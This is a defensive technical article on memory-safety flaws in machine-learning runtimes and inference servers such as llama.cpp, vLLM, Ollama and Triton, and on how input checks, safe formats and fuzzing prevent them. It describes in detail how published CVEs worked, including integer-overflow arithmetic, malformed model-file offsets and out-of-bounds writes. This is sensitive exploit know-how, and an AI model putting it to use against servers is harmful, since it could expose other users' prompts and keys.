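# Protecting machine-learning runtimes from memory-safety flaws: input checks, safe message formats, disabled operators, output limits and fuzzing

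## Where does untrusted data reach memory-unsafe code in a machine-learning runtime?

A machine-learning runtime is the software that loads a trained model and executes it. PyTorch and TensorFlow, general frameworks that people also use for training, each contain one. Engineers usually call a runtime for language models an inference engine, and llama.cpp and vLLM are widely used examples. An inference server is a runtime plus the network interface through which clients send it requests. A runtime mostly moves very large arrays of numbers through memory quickly, so programmers write its inner parts in C, C++ and GPU code. In these languages, the programmer must keep every read and write inside the memory allocated for it. A wrong size or index can therefore make the program access memory it should not, which is a memory-safety flaw. The flaw becomes a security problem when an outsider can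 choose the size or index.

### From a Python call to a kernel

The basic data structure is the tensor, an array of numbers with a data type and a shape. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a tensor of shape [3, 224, 224] and holds 150,528 numbers. The numbers are usually stored contiguously in memory, and the runtime calculates the position of each one from its indices and the tensor's shape. In a matrix with R rows and C columns, the element in row i and column j is at position i × C + j. This formula is valid only when 0 ≤ i < R and 0 ≤ j < C, and the calculation does not enforce those bounds.

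An operator is one computation step on tensors, such as a convolution or an image decode. The compiled code that carries it out is called a kernel, and one operator can have several, such as one for CPUs and one for GPUs. When a researcher calls an operator from Python, a thin layer converts the arguments into C++ objects. The runtime then selects a kernel for the data type and device, works out the shape of the result, allocates memory for it and starts the kernel's loops. These compiled loops check that an index is in range only where a programmer wrote the check, whereas Python checks every list index and raises an error if it is out of range.

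Much of the code in these runtimes is compiled. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports about 2.3 million lines of C and C++ and about 690,000 of Python in TensorFlow, and 1.2 million lines of C and C++ and 780,000 of Python in PyTorch. Checks are also spread across different layers. TensorFlow's eager mode, which runs each operator as soon as the Python line executes, skips the functions that infer shapes, along with any checks inside them.

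### One request through an inference server

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the components a request passes through. Before any client connects, a model loader reads the model file into memory and the server opens a port. A client then sends a prompt with settings such as a maximum answer length. A request parser turns the message into the engine's own data structures, and a job manager sets up a job alongside those already running. An input processor cuts the text into tokens, the units of text the model reads and writes.

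Each token is an integer, which the model first uses as an index into the embedding table. The table has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so token 17 selects row 17. If each row has d numbers, the row for token t begins at position t × d. A token number too large for the vocabulary would point past the end of the table.

Kernels run the selected rows through the model's layers and compute a score for every possible next token. The engine picks one, appends it and repeats. It keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and a resource manager allocates and frees the cache's memory. Finally, an output processor turns the tokens back into text and sends the reply. If the model spans several GPUs or machines, a communicator passes messages between the processes that run it.

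### Four entrances

Untrusted data can reach the runtime's memory-unsafe code through requests, model files, messages between the server's own processes, and values that the model generates.

Untrusted data arrives in requests, and even plain text can trigger a memory error. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566*, an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, describes a size comparison in llama.cpp's tokenizer that mixed signed and unsigned integers, so manipulated text could overflow a block on the heap, the pool from which a program takes memory as it runs. Many servers also accept images and audio, which decoders must unpack before the model can process them. Some also accept prompt embeddings, numeric vectors that a client sends in place of text. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes how the company's Dynamo server handles them. The client serializes a tensor and encodes it as text, then the server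 decodes it and passes it to vLLM, bypassing both the tokenizer and the embedding table. This lets the client supply a tensor, including its shape, directly to the engine, though an administrator has to switch the feature on.

Model files contain numbers that control how compiled code runs. In *AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 conference talk, Keys traces how offsets, shapes, block sizes and group indices in a file become allocations, loop bounds and memory addresses in native code. A file can parse without error even when two fields, each valid alone, contradict each other. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* records a flaw with a similar origin in llama.cpp's loader for GGUF, the model file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use. An integer overflow in the loading function can lead to reads and writes outside a heap block. People download model files from public hubs, and conversion tools rewrite them, so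 the person who loads a file often doesn't know who made it.

The server's own processes also exchange messages, and developers tend to assume that only trusted machines can send them. vLLM's developers meant its service for passing cached data between nodes to run on a private network. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an underlying PyTorch component listened on every network interface regardless of the address the administrator set, and an attacker could take control of the server by sending a malicious serialized message. The same assumption lay behind ShadowMQ, a set of flaws that spread as developers copied message-handling code from one engine to another. Such attacks often need no memory-safety flaw, because some forms of deserialization, the step that turns bytes back into program objects, can run code by design.

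Model output is the easiest entry point to overlook because it originates inside the server, but both the prompt's writer and the model's maker influence it. The runtime must convert each generated token to text, and *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists CVE-2025-49847, a buffer overflow in llama.cpp's code for this conversion. The oversized value comes from the vocabulary in the model file, so one flaw can involve two entry points. Other code searches the text for structures such as tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding program to run a function. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collected 116 vulnerabilities from software built around language models, cites remote code execution in vLLM's tool-call parser for the Qwen3-Coder model.

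### What goes wrong, and how badly

Integer overflow happens when a result does not fit into the type that holds it. For example, a tensor of 40,000 by 30,000 numbers at four bytes each needs 4,800,000,000 bytes. An unsigned 32-bit integer wraps around to zero after 4,294,967,295, so code that stores the size in one gets 505,032,704. The runtime then allocates about half a gigabyte, and a kernel that loops over the true shape runs far past the end of it. The overflow itself only produces the wrong size, and the invalid memory access happens in a later step. Conversions between types can have the same effect. Lai and colleagues cite CVE-2019-16778, in which TensorFlow converted a 64-bit value to 32 bits and a heap overflow followed.

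An out-of-bounds access is a read or write before the start or past the end of an allocated block. Overflow or a bad index can cause one. In one TensorFlow operator, the argument that selects a tensor's axis could validly be −1, but the check also accepted smaller values, and the kernel then accessed memory before the start of the block.

A use-after-free occurs when a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again, by which point the block may hold something else. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*, a news report from August 2026 on findings presented at that security conference, describes a case in llama-server, llama.cpp's inference server. An optional setting unloads the model when the server has been idle for some time. The unloading could release the model or its vocabulary while another worker was still using them to process a request. Checking the request's contents would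 not prevent this, because every size and index in it might be valid.

The mildest consequence of such a flaw is a crash, which denies service to everyone else using the server. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists a vLLM flaw in the validation of an array index with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. Disclosure is worse, because an out-of-bounds read can return whatever lies beside the block, which on a shared server might be another person's prompt. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* lists an out-of-bounds read, CVE-2026-7482 (nicknamed Bleeding Llama), in the code Ollama uses to process GGUF files. The most serious consequence is remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own instructions on the machine. This generally takes an out-of-bounds write or a use after free, plus knowledge of the memory layout, which a disclosure flaw can provide.

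A memory-safety flaw can make a server read the wrong memory without crashing or showing any other symptom. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs, most of them silent memory errors, in operators of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu.

### What the studies counted

Three large studies give an idea of how common these flaws are and where they come from. Their data end in September 2021, January 2023 and December 2024, so they don't cover more recent flaws.

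The earliest study, *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023), searched the code histories of seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy, for security-related words. The search found 5,609 changes, of which 683 were kept as vulnerability fixes after manual review. The largest category is "memory", with 226 cases (33%), but 133 of these are memory leaks, meaning that the program never frees the memory, not that it discloses secrets. Only six are uses after free. Buffer overflows and out-of-bounds accesses form a separate category of 96 cases, so flaws of the kind described above make up about 15% of the sample. Another 145 cases are integer overflows, some of which corrupt memory while others only produce wrong numbers.

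The root causes are more useful to a defender. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues attributed 215 cases to mishandled data types and their properties. The most common cause in that group was failure to validate a property of a tensor or array, such as its shape or rank, with 73 cases, 42 of them in TensorFlow. The most common fix, used in 78 cases, was to add the missing check. The researchers also compared their results with earlier work on ordinary software, where errors in program logic dominate, and found that the emphasis on numeric types and tensor properties was specific to machine-learning libraries.

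A broader study by Lai and colleagues covered five frameworks (TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe). It combined 443 official CVEs, the public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities, with merged code changes that matched a list of security terms. Two of the researchers labelled every item independently and agreed closely. They identified 3,049 vulnerabilities and sorted them into seven groups by root cause. The largest group, poor control of computational resources, had 950 cases and includes unvalidated tensor shapes, wrong type conversions and uses after free. Incorrect calculation, which covers integer overflow and division by zero, had 418.

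These totals should not serve as a rate of exploitable flaws. Both teams found most of their cases by keyword, and both counted things that an attacker might never reach, including dead code in the larger study. TensorFlow supplied 2,154 of the 3,049 cases and 407 of the 443 CVEs, and it was the only one of the five projects that maintained its own security advisories. Its count of CVEs rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021, which reflects how hard people were looking and how diligently the project published at least as much as the quality of the code. The finding about causes holds despite these objections, because two teams with different categories both put missing validation of tensor properties near the top. Their samples overlap in TensorFlow and PyTorch, though, so the two results are not fully independent.

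Liu and colleagues studied bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities, in inference engines rather than frameworks. They sampled closed bug reports from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM and kept 929. The symptom was a crash in 65% of them, and many of these crashes were failures to build or start the engine. Faulty handling of input and output caused only 41 of the bugs, including ten from badly parsed requests. Mismatched tensor shapes caused 53, and incorrect release of memory or other resources caused four.

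These reports come from people who were trying to get the software to work, and such users rarely send a tensor whose declared shape contradicts its contents. An attacker will send such tensors deliberately, so the input path may still be unsound.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. Memory corruption was not among the most frequent weaknesses, but the sample includes a lot of software that runs above the runtime, so this does not show that kernels have improved. Attackers often have easier ways in than memory corruption, and a server with flawless C++ could still be compromised through one unsafe message decoder.

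### What the projects treat as untrusted

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what the project's maintainers have promised. The security documents of TensorFlow, PyTorch, llama.cpp and vLLM apply different criteria to each point where untrusted data enters the runtime.

Much of the responsibility for model files lies with whoever loads them. *Using TensorFlow Securely* states that models are programs and that running an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. TensorFlow's maintainers recognise memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. Many of the operator flaws that received CVEs in 2021 and 2022 would probably not qualify today, which is another reason not to compare CVE counts across years.

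PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, takes the same view of models and also ranks safetensors, a format that stores only weights, above other file formats. It describes PyTorch's restricted loading mode as "secure to our knowledge". In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) recorded a flaw in that mode that could let a malicious checkpoint, a file of saved weights, corrupt memory and potentially execute code.

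llama.cpp's position is less clear. Its *Security Policy*, as of March 2026, covers the directory that contains the GGUF loader, so a parsing flaw there would seem to qualify. But the policy also excludes every topic in its usage advice, including untrusted models. All three projects recommend a sandbox for models of doubtful origin.

All four projects give nearly the same advice about internal messages, which is to keep them on a private network. PyTorch's distributed features and TensorFlow's server have no authorization and execute what they receive without checks. llama.cpp's maintainers advise against using either its RPC server or llama-server on an untrusted network. vLLM's *Security* guide describes all traffic between nodes as insecure by default. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes code execution through deserialization in PyTorch's distributed module. Several parties dispute the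 entry, arguing that the feature is supposed to work this way. Whichever side is right, only a firewall changes the exposure.

Requests get the most protection, but it has gaps. TensorFlow's maintainers consider eight input formats, including PNG, GIF and WAV, safe to accept from untrusted sources, and want all others, such as video, handled in a sandbox. vLLM limits the size of media and embeddings, but its API key protects only some of the server's endpoints. Anyone who can reach the server can use others that run the model or pause the server without a key. vLLM's guide tells administrators to put the server behind a reverse proxy that forwards requests only to the endpoints they mean to expose.

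llama.cpp accepts reports about llama-server but not about bugs that can lead to denial of service. ngxson (2026), in *security*, a change that the project merged that January, had narrowed what it considers a vulnerability. The vLLM indexing flaw that affected nothing but availability received a public advisory, whereas a comparable crash in llama-server would be an ordinary bug. Someone who runs both and watches only the CVE feed will learn about one of them.

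The four documents give the least attention to values the model generates. vLLM's guide warns that its optional code interpreter runs model-written code in a container without network isolation by default. The other three do not discuss a model's output as input to the runtime's own code.

### Five measures and three effects

Defenders can use five kinds of measure to protect the memory-unsafe code behind these entry points. Size and format checks reject incoming data whose shapes, types or indices the code cannot handle. Safe message formats carry only data, so decoding a message cannot run instructions hidden in it. Disabling operators, decoders and optional features that a deployment does not need removes code that parses complex input. Output limits cap the number of tokens, sequences or bytes the server can produce for a single request. Fuzzing runs the code on large numbers of generated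 inputs to find those that make it fail.

A measure can remove a flaw, make it unreachable, or limit the damage it allows, and confusing these effects leads to false confidence. Suppose an image decoder computes a buffer size in 32 bits. A developer who widens the variable to 64 bits and checks the result removes the flaw for every program that uses the new version. An administrator who turns off image input makes the flaw unreachable, but the faulty code is still on the machine, and an attacker could reach it by a second route, such as an address the administrator forgot. Running the decoder in a separate process without network access or secrets leaves the flaw present and reachable, but limits what an attacker gains from it.

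A measure's effect can depend on where it is applied. A bounds check inside the kernel removes the flaw, but the same check in the request parser only blocks the path through that parser, and a model file can still reach the kernel without passing the check. Disabling a feature makes its flaws unreachable for as long as it stays disabled. Fuzzing does none of these by itself. It produces a list of failing inputs, and the runtime remains just as vulnerable until someone fixes the code and the people who run it install the fix.

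## How do size and format checks prevent memory corruption?

The order of size and format checks matters because later checks use values that earlier ones established. Code can compute a tensor's size in bytes only after it has determined the data type, and it can check whether an index is in bounds only after it has validated the shape.

Suppose a client sends a photograph of shape [3, 224, 224] as four-byte floating-point numbers. The message should have a header that declares the type and shape, followed by 150,528 numbers that take up 602,112 bytes. The client writes the header, so any number in it may be wrong.

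### Cap the request size

The server should stop reading a request once it exceeds the largest size a legitimate client would need, which for a photograph might be one megabyte. This cap limits the memory taken up by the data a client sends, but a short message can still declare that it contains far more data than it does. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-65315*, an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, Ollama used string lengths, dimension counts and array counts from GGUF files as allocation sizes without comparing them to the bytes left in the file. A file smaller than one kilobyte could trigger an out-of-memory error that ended the server process. A loader can prevent this by rejecting any length or count too large for the remaining bytes. For example, if 800 bytes remain and each entry takes at least eight, the file cannot contain more than 100 entries.

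A client can also influence the size of an allocation without declaring a number. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports two flaws of this kind, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, in how NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server handled HTTP requests. Triton's networking library stores an incoming request in one or more segments. Triton counted the segments and reserved 16 bytes for each on the stack, the memory that holds the local variables of running functions. A stack usually has a fixed limit of a few megabytes, and `alloca`, the function Triton used to reserve the space, returns no error when too little is left.

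HTTP lets a client send a request body in any number of small pieces, which could split the stored request into very many segments. The engineer had at first considered the problem theoretical because an ordinary request arrives in one segment. Each piece took the client six bytes to send and used 16 bytes of the server's stack. With Triton's default settings, a 3 MB request was enough to crash the server, which at that ratio means about 8 MB of stack. A cap on request size could have prevented the crash only by refusing requests of that size, and a batch of six photographs like the one above is larger than that.

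The server did not check whether the array would fit before reserving space for it. NVIDIA's fix, in release 25.07 of August 2025, moved the array to the heap and added code that catches a failed allocation and returns an error to the client. The fix does not limit the number of segments, so the array still grows with that number and a cap on the request still helps. NVIDIA also added tests to keep the pattern from coming back.

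At least one of the two bugs was more than five years old, and ordinary inference requests could reach the faulty code. Triton leaves authentication off by default for most routes. Both flaws received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the engineer at Trail of Bits demonstrated only a crash. The engineer found some promising leads but no way to run code. Other researchers did run code in Triton, through a separate chain of flaws involving shared memory.

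### Check the data type and rank

A message usually gives the data type as a small number, which the runtime uses to look up the element size in a table. An unknown type number would select an entry past the table's end, so the code must check the number before the lookup. llama.cpp's RPC server, which runs tensor operations for another machine, made this check too late, in an internal assertion that shut the server down when a malformed message made it fail. The llama.cpp change *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling* tests the type number before the server builds a tensor from it and returns an error if the number is invalid. The assertion already prevented possible memory corruption by crashing the server, but with the earlier check the server rejects the message and keeps running.

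A tensor's rank is its number of dimensions. If a runtime stores each shape in an array with room for four dimensions, as llama.cpp does, a loader that doesn't check rank could write a fifth past the end of the array. Too low a rank is also dangerous, because an image operator that reads the third entry of the shape will read past the end of the shape if the tensor has only two dimensions. The check should also reject negative dimensions, because −1 becomes 2^64 − 1 when converted to an unsigned 64-bit integer.

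### Compute the byte count without overflow

A tensor's size in bytes is its element size multiplied by all its dimensions. A tensor of shape (2^31, 2^31) with four-byte elements needs 4 × 2^31 × 2^31 = 2^64 bytes, about 18 billion gigabytes. The largest unsigned 64-bit integer is 2^64 − 1, so the result wraps around to 0. The tensor then passes any check for excessive size, and the runtime allocates an empty block.

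The code therefore has to test before each multiplication whether the result will fit. For a running product p and a next dimension d greater than 0, p × d fits exactly when

p ≤ ⌊(2^64 − 1) / d⌋.

The division on the right cannot overflow. In the example, the running product starts at 4, and the first dimension raises it to 2^33. For the second dimension, the limit is ⌊(2^64 − 1) / 2^31⌋ = 2^33 − 1, which is one less than the running product, so the code rejects the tensor. A dimension of 0 makes the tensor empty, and the code must handle that case before dividing. GCC and Clang also offer a checked multiplication that reports whether the product overflowed.

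llama.cpp had almost exactly this flaw. Its size function multiplied each dimension, less one, by the distance in bytes between neighbouring elements along that dimension, and added up the results. As llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) explains, a GGUF file could make one of these products 2^42 × 2^22 = 2^64, which wrapped to 0. The function then returned about 4 MB for a tensor that needed more than 2^64 bytes.

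The loader checked for overflow, but tested only whether the number of elements fit into a signed 64-bit integer. A count of about 2^62 passed this test, but multiplying it by the element size of four then caused an overflow. The advisory suggests rejecting a tensor when its element count exceeds the largest representable size divided by the element size. It also suggests using checked multiplication inside the size function, which would protect other callers too.

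Sums need the same care, as the earlier loader flaw CVE-2025-53630 shows. ggml's *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, an advisory for the tensor library inside llama.cpp, explains that the loader added up the sizes of all tensors to decide how much memory to allocate. In the advisory's test case, two tensors had a combined size of 2^64 + 1,024 bytes, so the total wrapped to 1,024. The loader also checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended, but that check passed because the total wrapped only when the loader added the last tensor. The second tensor's address then lay far outside the small block of allocated memory. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-27940*, the fix overlooked another calculation in the same function, which the developers had to correct separately.

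A size check can also fail if the code first converts a value to a smaller type, because the check and the operation it protects may then use different values. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* describes an overflow of this kind in llama.cpp's conversion of tokens to text. The function converted the length of the token's text to a signed 32-bit integer before comparing it with the size of the output buffer, but then used the original length for the copy. A length of 3,000,000,000 becomes −1,294,967,296 in that type, so the buffer appears large enough and the copy overflows it.

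Some languages also offer an addition that stops at the largest representable value instead of wrapping. This is safe here because the result is still too large to pass the size check, but the error message can be misleading. In June 2026, a contributor to candle, Hugging Face's Rust machine-learning library, replaced such an addition in a proposed change to its GGUF loader. The new version reports that a tensor's offset overflowed, while the old one would have reported that the tensor was longer than the file.

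### Compare the declared length with the actual length

After the server calculates the byte count from the header, it must check that it has received exactly that many bytes, which is 602,112 for the photograph. In a model file, each tensor also has an offset, the position where its data begins, and the loader must check that the data ends within the file.

The obvious test, `offset + size <= length`, can accept an invalid offset because the sum can wrap. For example, if a file has 1,000,000 bytes, an offset of 2^64 − 16 and a size of 32 add up to 2^64 + 16, which wraps to 16 and passes the test. Adding 2^64 − 16 to a 64-bit address is the same as subtracting 16, so the program starts reading 16 bytes before the beginning of the block.

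A test that cannot wrap uses subtraction:

`offset <= length && size <= length - offset`

The left half rejects the example because 2^64 − 16 is greater than 1,000,000. The right half runs only if the offset is within the file, so the subtraction cannot go below zero. Without the left half, length − offset would wrap to 1,000,016, and the size of 32 would pass the check.

A parser should check that enough input remains each time it moves forward. *CVE-2026-47748*, an entry in the security company Rapid7's database, describes a missing check of this kind in stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ runtime for image-generating models. Its parser for PyTorch checkpoint files advanced by N bytes in many places without first testing whether N bytes were left, so a truncated file could make it read past the end of the buffer. The safe check compares N with the number of bytes between the current position and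 the end.

In one place, Ollama did not compare a tensor's declared size with the data actually present, which caused CVE-2026-7482, nicknamed Bleeding Llama. When a user creates a model from an uploaded GGUF file, Ollama can convert its numbers to another format, usually a less precise one that takes less memory. This is called quantization. In the source code of Ollama 0.9.0, the quantizer tries to read as many bytes as the tensor's header implies, but if the file ends early, the read function returns a short buffer and no error. The quantizer then passes this buffer to a conversion loop, along with an element count calculated by multiplying the declared dimensions, without checking that the buffer holds enough data for that count.

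If a header declared one million two-byte numbers but only 1,000 bytes followed, Ollama's quantizer read another 1,999,000 bytes from whatever came next on the heap. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, shows that those bytes could include other users' prompts and the server's environment variables, which often contain access keys. Ollama saved the quantizer's output in the new model, from which an attacker could recover the data. Ollama's server code is in Go, which normally stops a program that reads past the end of an array. The quantizer bypassed that protection with Go's `unsafe` package, and Cyera found that no other part of Ollama did this.

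Ollama's developers added two checks in version 0.17.1, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw. The loader now compares each tensor's offset plus size with the file's length before reading, and the quantizer checks the length of its data again just before the unsafe read. The loader's check rejects a bad file early, and the quantizer's check would still work if a developer later added a way to reach that code without going through the loader. Because offset plus size can overflow, the loader's comparison is safe only if it uses checked addition, or if it confirms that the offset is within the file and then compares the size with the number of bytes remaining.

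The number of exposed servers is less certain. Cyera estimated that roughly 300,000 were on the public internet and said Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. The CVE Program says it listens only on the local machine by default, and attributes the exposure to a documented setting that many people change.

The fix was ready on 25 February 2026, 23 days after Cyera's report, but the CVE did not appear until May. Cyera had warned that users would not recognise the update as urgent unless the developers marked it as a security fix. In April, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors disclose vulnerabilities, published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) about CVE-2026-5757, which a different researcher had found with the help of AI. The note describes the same missing comparison in the same quantizer, so the two identifiers probably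 refer to one flaw. It also states that no patch was available and that CERT/CC had been unable to reach the vendor. Administrators who read it in April had good reason to disable model uploads, but would not have learned that an update could help.

### Check every index against its range

Once the shape is reliable, the code can check values that select positions within the tensor. An index i into a dimension of length n must satisfy 0 ≤ i < n, but programmers sometimes check only one of these bounds. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's runtime for models in the ONNX exchange format, has an operator that keeps a language model from repeating phrases and uses token numbers as positions in an array of scores. ONNX Runtime's *Validate token_id bounds in NGramRepeatBlock to prevent OOB write* says that the CPU version checked that each number was below the vocabulary size but not that it was at least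 0. The GPU version checked neither bound. A model file with negative token numbers could make the operator write before the start of the array.

Other operators accept negative indices and count back from the end, as Python does. The valid range is then −n ≤ i < n, and the code adds n to a negative index only after checking it. Tests for such an operator need indices that are too low as well as too high. ONNX Runtime's *Validate GatherBlockQuantized CUDA indices bounds* adds tests of both kinds for an operator that looks up entries in a compressed table.

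Even a valid index can lead to an invalid address if the code calculates the position in too small a type. This happened in the GPU version of an ONNX Runtime operator called Gather, which can select rows from an embedding table. In a table with 8,960 numbers per row, the last number of row 239,674 is at position

239,674 × 8,960 + 8,959 = 2,147,487,999.

The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so the calculation overflowed. The table in the bug report had 262,144 rows, and the overflow affected every row from 239,674 onwards. Ordinary text could trigger it in a model with a large vocabulary, and no range check on the token number would have caught it. The developers fixed it by doing the whole calculation in 64 bits.

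### Check fields against each other

The last checks concern fields that are each valid alone but inconsistent with each other. In the talk, at the CanSecWest security conference, Keys described three recurring failures of this kind in vLLM, llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite and other runtimes and tools. In an extent disagreement, two parts of a program use different sizes for the same data, as happened in Ollama's quantizer. In a cardinality mismatch, two arrays that should correspond entry by entry have different numbers of entries. In an invalid index domain, an array of indices contains positions that do not exist in the array it refers to.

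Keys' example from GPTQModel, a library that compresses and runs language models, involves indices of this last kind. Such libraries store weights as small integers and divide them into groups, each with its own scale, the factor that converts the integers back to ordinary numbers. A separate array, `g_idx`, gives the group number for each row of weights. If a layer has 4,096 rows in groups of 128, it has 32 groups, and every value in `g_idx` must lie between 0 and 31. A value of 40 is a valid integer and would be correct in a layer with 64 groups, but in this layer it makes the kernel read past the end of the scales.

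Keys traced values from a checkpoint file to such a read in GPU memory. The read occurs in a kernel written in Triton, a GPU programming language unrelated to NVIDIA's server of the same name. OSV's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) lists `g_idx` as the field responsible and 7.3.0 as the first fixed version. It rates the severity at only 2.1 out of 10, presumably because the stray values feed into the model's arithmetic, which would make them hard for an attacker to recover.

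ONNX Runtime had the same flaw with the same field. Its multiplication operator for compressed weights used the values in `g_idx` directly as positions in the array of scales, on both CPU and GPU, until *Validate g_idx values in MatMulNBits to prevent OOB read* added a range check. The file does not enforce the relation between the two arrays, so the developers of every program that uses them must know about it and check it themselves. Requests contain such relations too. For example, each row of a prompt embedding must have as many numbers as the model expects, and vLLM has had flaws in this area.

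A missing check of this kind is not always a vulnerability, and Keys separates four levels of evidence. The weakest is a suspicion from reading the source code. The second shows that a file can get through the loader to the suspect code, the third shows the compiled code making an invalid memory access, and the strongest demonstrates a consequence for the user. An automated source-code scan first pointed to the Triton Inference Server flaws, but it took manual work to produce a crash.

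### Check at the boundary or in every operator

Developers can put these checks where data enters the server, or inside each operator that uses the data. Checking sizes and shapes on entry takes a few dozen comparisons, which is trivial beside the billions of calculations a model performs for one request. Checking there also lets the server reject an invalid request with a clear error before it allocates memory for a tensor.

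But a boundary check cannot cover an index that one operator computes for another while the model is running. A check inside the operator can, but developers have to write it for each operator, data type and device, and they can easily miss one. ONNX Runtime's developers added the `g_idx` test for 4-bit weights, but the GPU code for 8-bit weights lacked it until *Validate MatMulNBits 8-bit g_idx bounds on CUDA* added it. They also left a gap in RoiAlign, an operator that extracts regions from a batch of images and takes an image number for each region. Their first fix checked those numbers only when they were in CPU memory, although the developers knew that the GPU version had the same flaw.

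ONNX Runtime's developers left the GPU out of the index check for RoiAlign because they considered copying the indices back to the CPU too slow. The CPU normally sends work to the GPU well ahead of time and doesn't wait for results, but to check indices in GPU memory, it has to wait for the copy to arrive. The copy could also prevent the use of CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU work that run again without step-by-step instructions from the CPU.

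Even very small transfers between the CPU and GPU can make the CPU wait. PyTorch's *Host-to-device syncs are bad too* (2026) gives an example in which creating a tensor of three different numbers on the CPU and copying it to the GPU makes the CPU wait for all the work already in the queue.

For RoiAlign, the developers therefore put the check in the GPU kernel. The CPU passes the number of images to the kernel, which checks every image number against that count. If an image number is out of range, the kernel writes 0 for that element and skips the read. The developers say the effect on speed is negligible but give no measurement.

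Working around a bad index without reporting it prevents the invalid read but hides the error. In ONNX Runtime, the code for rotary embeddings, which tell a language model each token's position in the text, handles bad positions differently on the CPU and GPU. The CPU version rejects a position outside the valid range with an error message. The GPU kernel cannot return an error, so it passes the data through unchanged and the request continues. A client may then receive a wrong answer with no sign that anything failed. For 8-bit weights, the developers used both methods. The operator checks the group indices and returns an error if any are invalid before it starts the kernel, and the kernel also forces any bad index into the valid range.

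*Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) provides the best measurement of the overhead of checks inside kernels. It compares three compiled versions of the same two kernels: one without checks, one with a check at every memory access, and one with checks that the compiler had moved or removed where it could. One kernel multiplied two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, and the other computed attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another, over 8,192 positions. All versions produced identical results.

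| Kernel | No checks | Check at every access | Optimized placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1.00× | 1.17× | 1.00× |
| Attention | 1.00× | 1.22× | 1.02× |

*Running time relative to the unchecked kernel, on an NVIDIA RTX 5090.*

A slowdown of 17 to 22% is large for an operator that runs constantly, and it helps explain why programmers leave checks out. Most of the slowdown was avoidable. After optimization, the matrix kernel contained no checks, because the system could establish that it was safe before its loops began. The attention kernel kept four checks, which ran once each time the program entered the inner loop rather than on every pass.

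These two kernels are easier to check because the positions they access follow from the tensor's shape and the loop counters. A compiler can't check a token number or a value in `g_idx` in advance, because the value is unknown until the program reads it. The program must instead check each such value once at run time. This still takes much less computation than checking every memory access, because a single token number selects a row of thousands of numbers.

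Developers can also try to prove that a kernel is safe, so that it needs no internal checks. *KernelArmor* (2026) does this for existing GPU code, using AI agents to establish memory safety under an explicit contract, a list of conditions that the kernel's inputs must meet. Unlike testing on sample inputs, such a proof covers every input that satisfies the contract. The calling code must then ensure that its inputs meet the contract. For example, if the contract requires every group index to be below the number of groups, the caller must either check the indices or get them from code that guarantees this.

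## Why do flaws survive after input checks are added?

Between November 2025 and August 2026, three advisories appeared for the same invalid memory write in vLLM. vLLM's developers released a fix for each, but the first two left a way to reach the write. The flaw was in the code that loads prompt embeddings from clients, and it involved sparse tensors, which store positions as well as values.

### One invalid write and three fixes

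A sparse tensor stores an array of mostly zeros as a list of the non-zero values, a list of their positions and the shape of the full array. A 1,000 by 4,096 array with 50 non-zero entries needs 50 values and 50 pairs of indices, while the ordinary dense form needs 4,096,000 numbers.

To convert a sparse tensor to a dense one, a program allocates a block of zeros for the declared shape and writes each value at its position. Suppose the declared shape is 10 rows of 4,096 numbers, which occupy positions 0 to 40,959. If an entry's row number is 12, the program writes at position 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 or later, past the end of the block. A negative row number makes it write before the start. The sender chooses both the value and the position, which makes this more dangerous than a write that merely runs over the end.

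In vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, the function that received prompt embeddings decoded the client's text into bytes and passed them to PyTorch's restricted loader, which is meant to keep a file from running code. The function then checked that the result was a tensor of one of three floating-point types and converted it to a dense tensor. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) explains that neither vLLM nor the loader checked a sparse tensor's indices against its shape, so any API user could cause an out-of-bounds write (CVE-2025-62164). The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and describes a crash as certain and code execution as possible.

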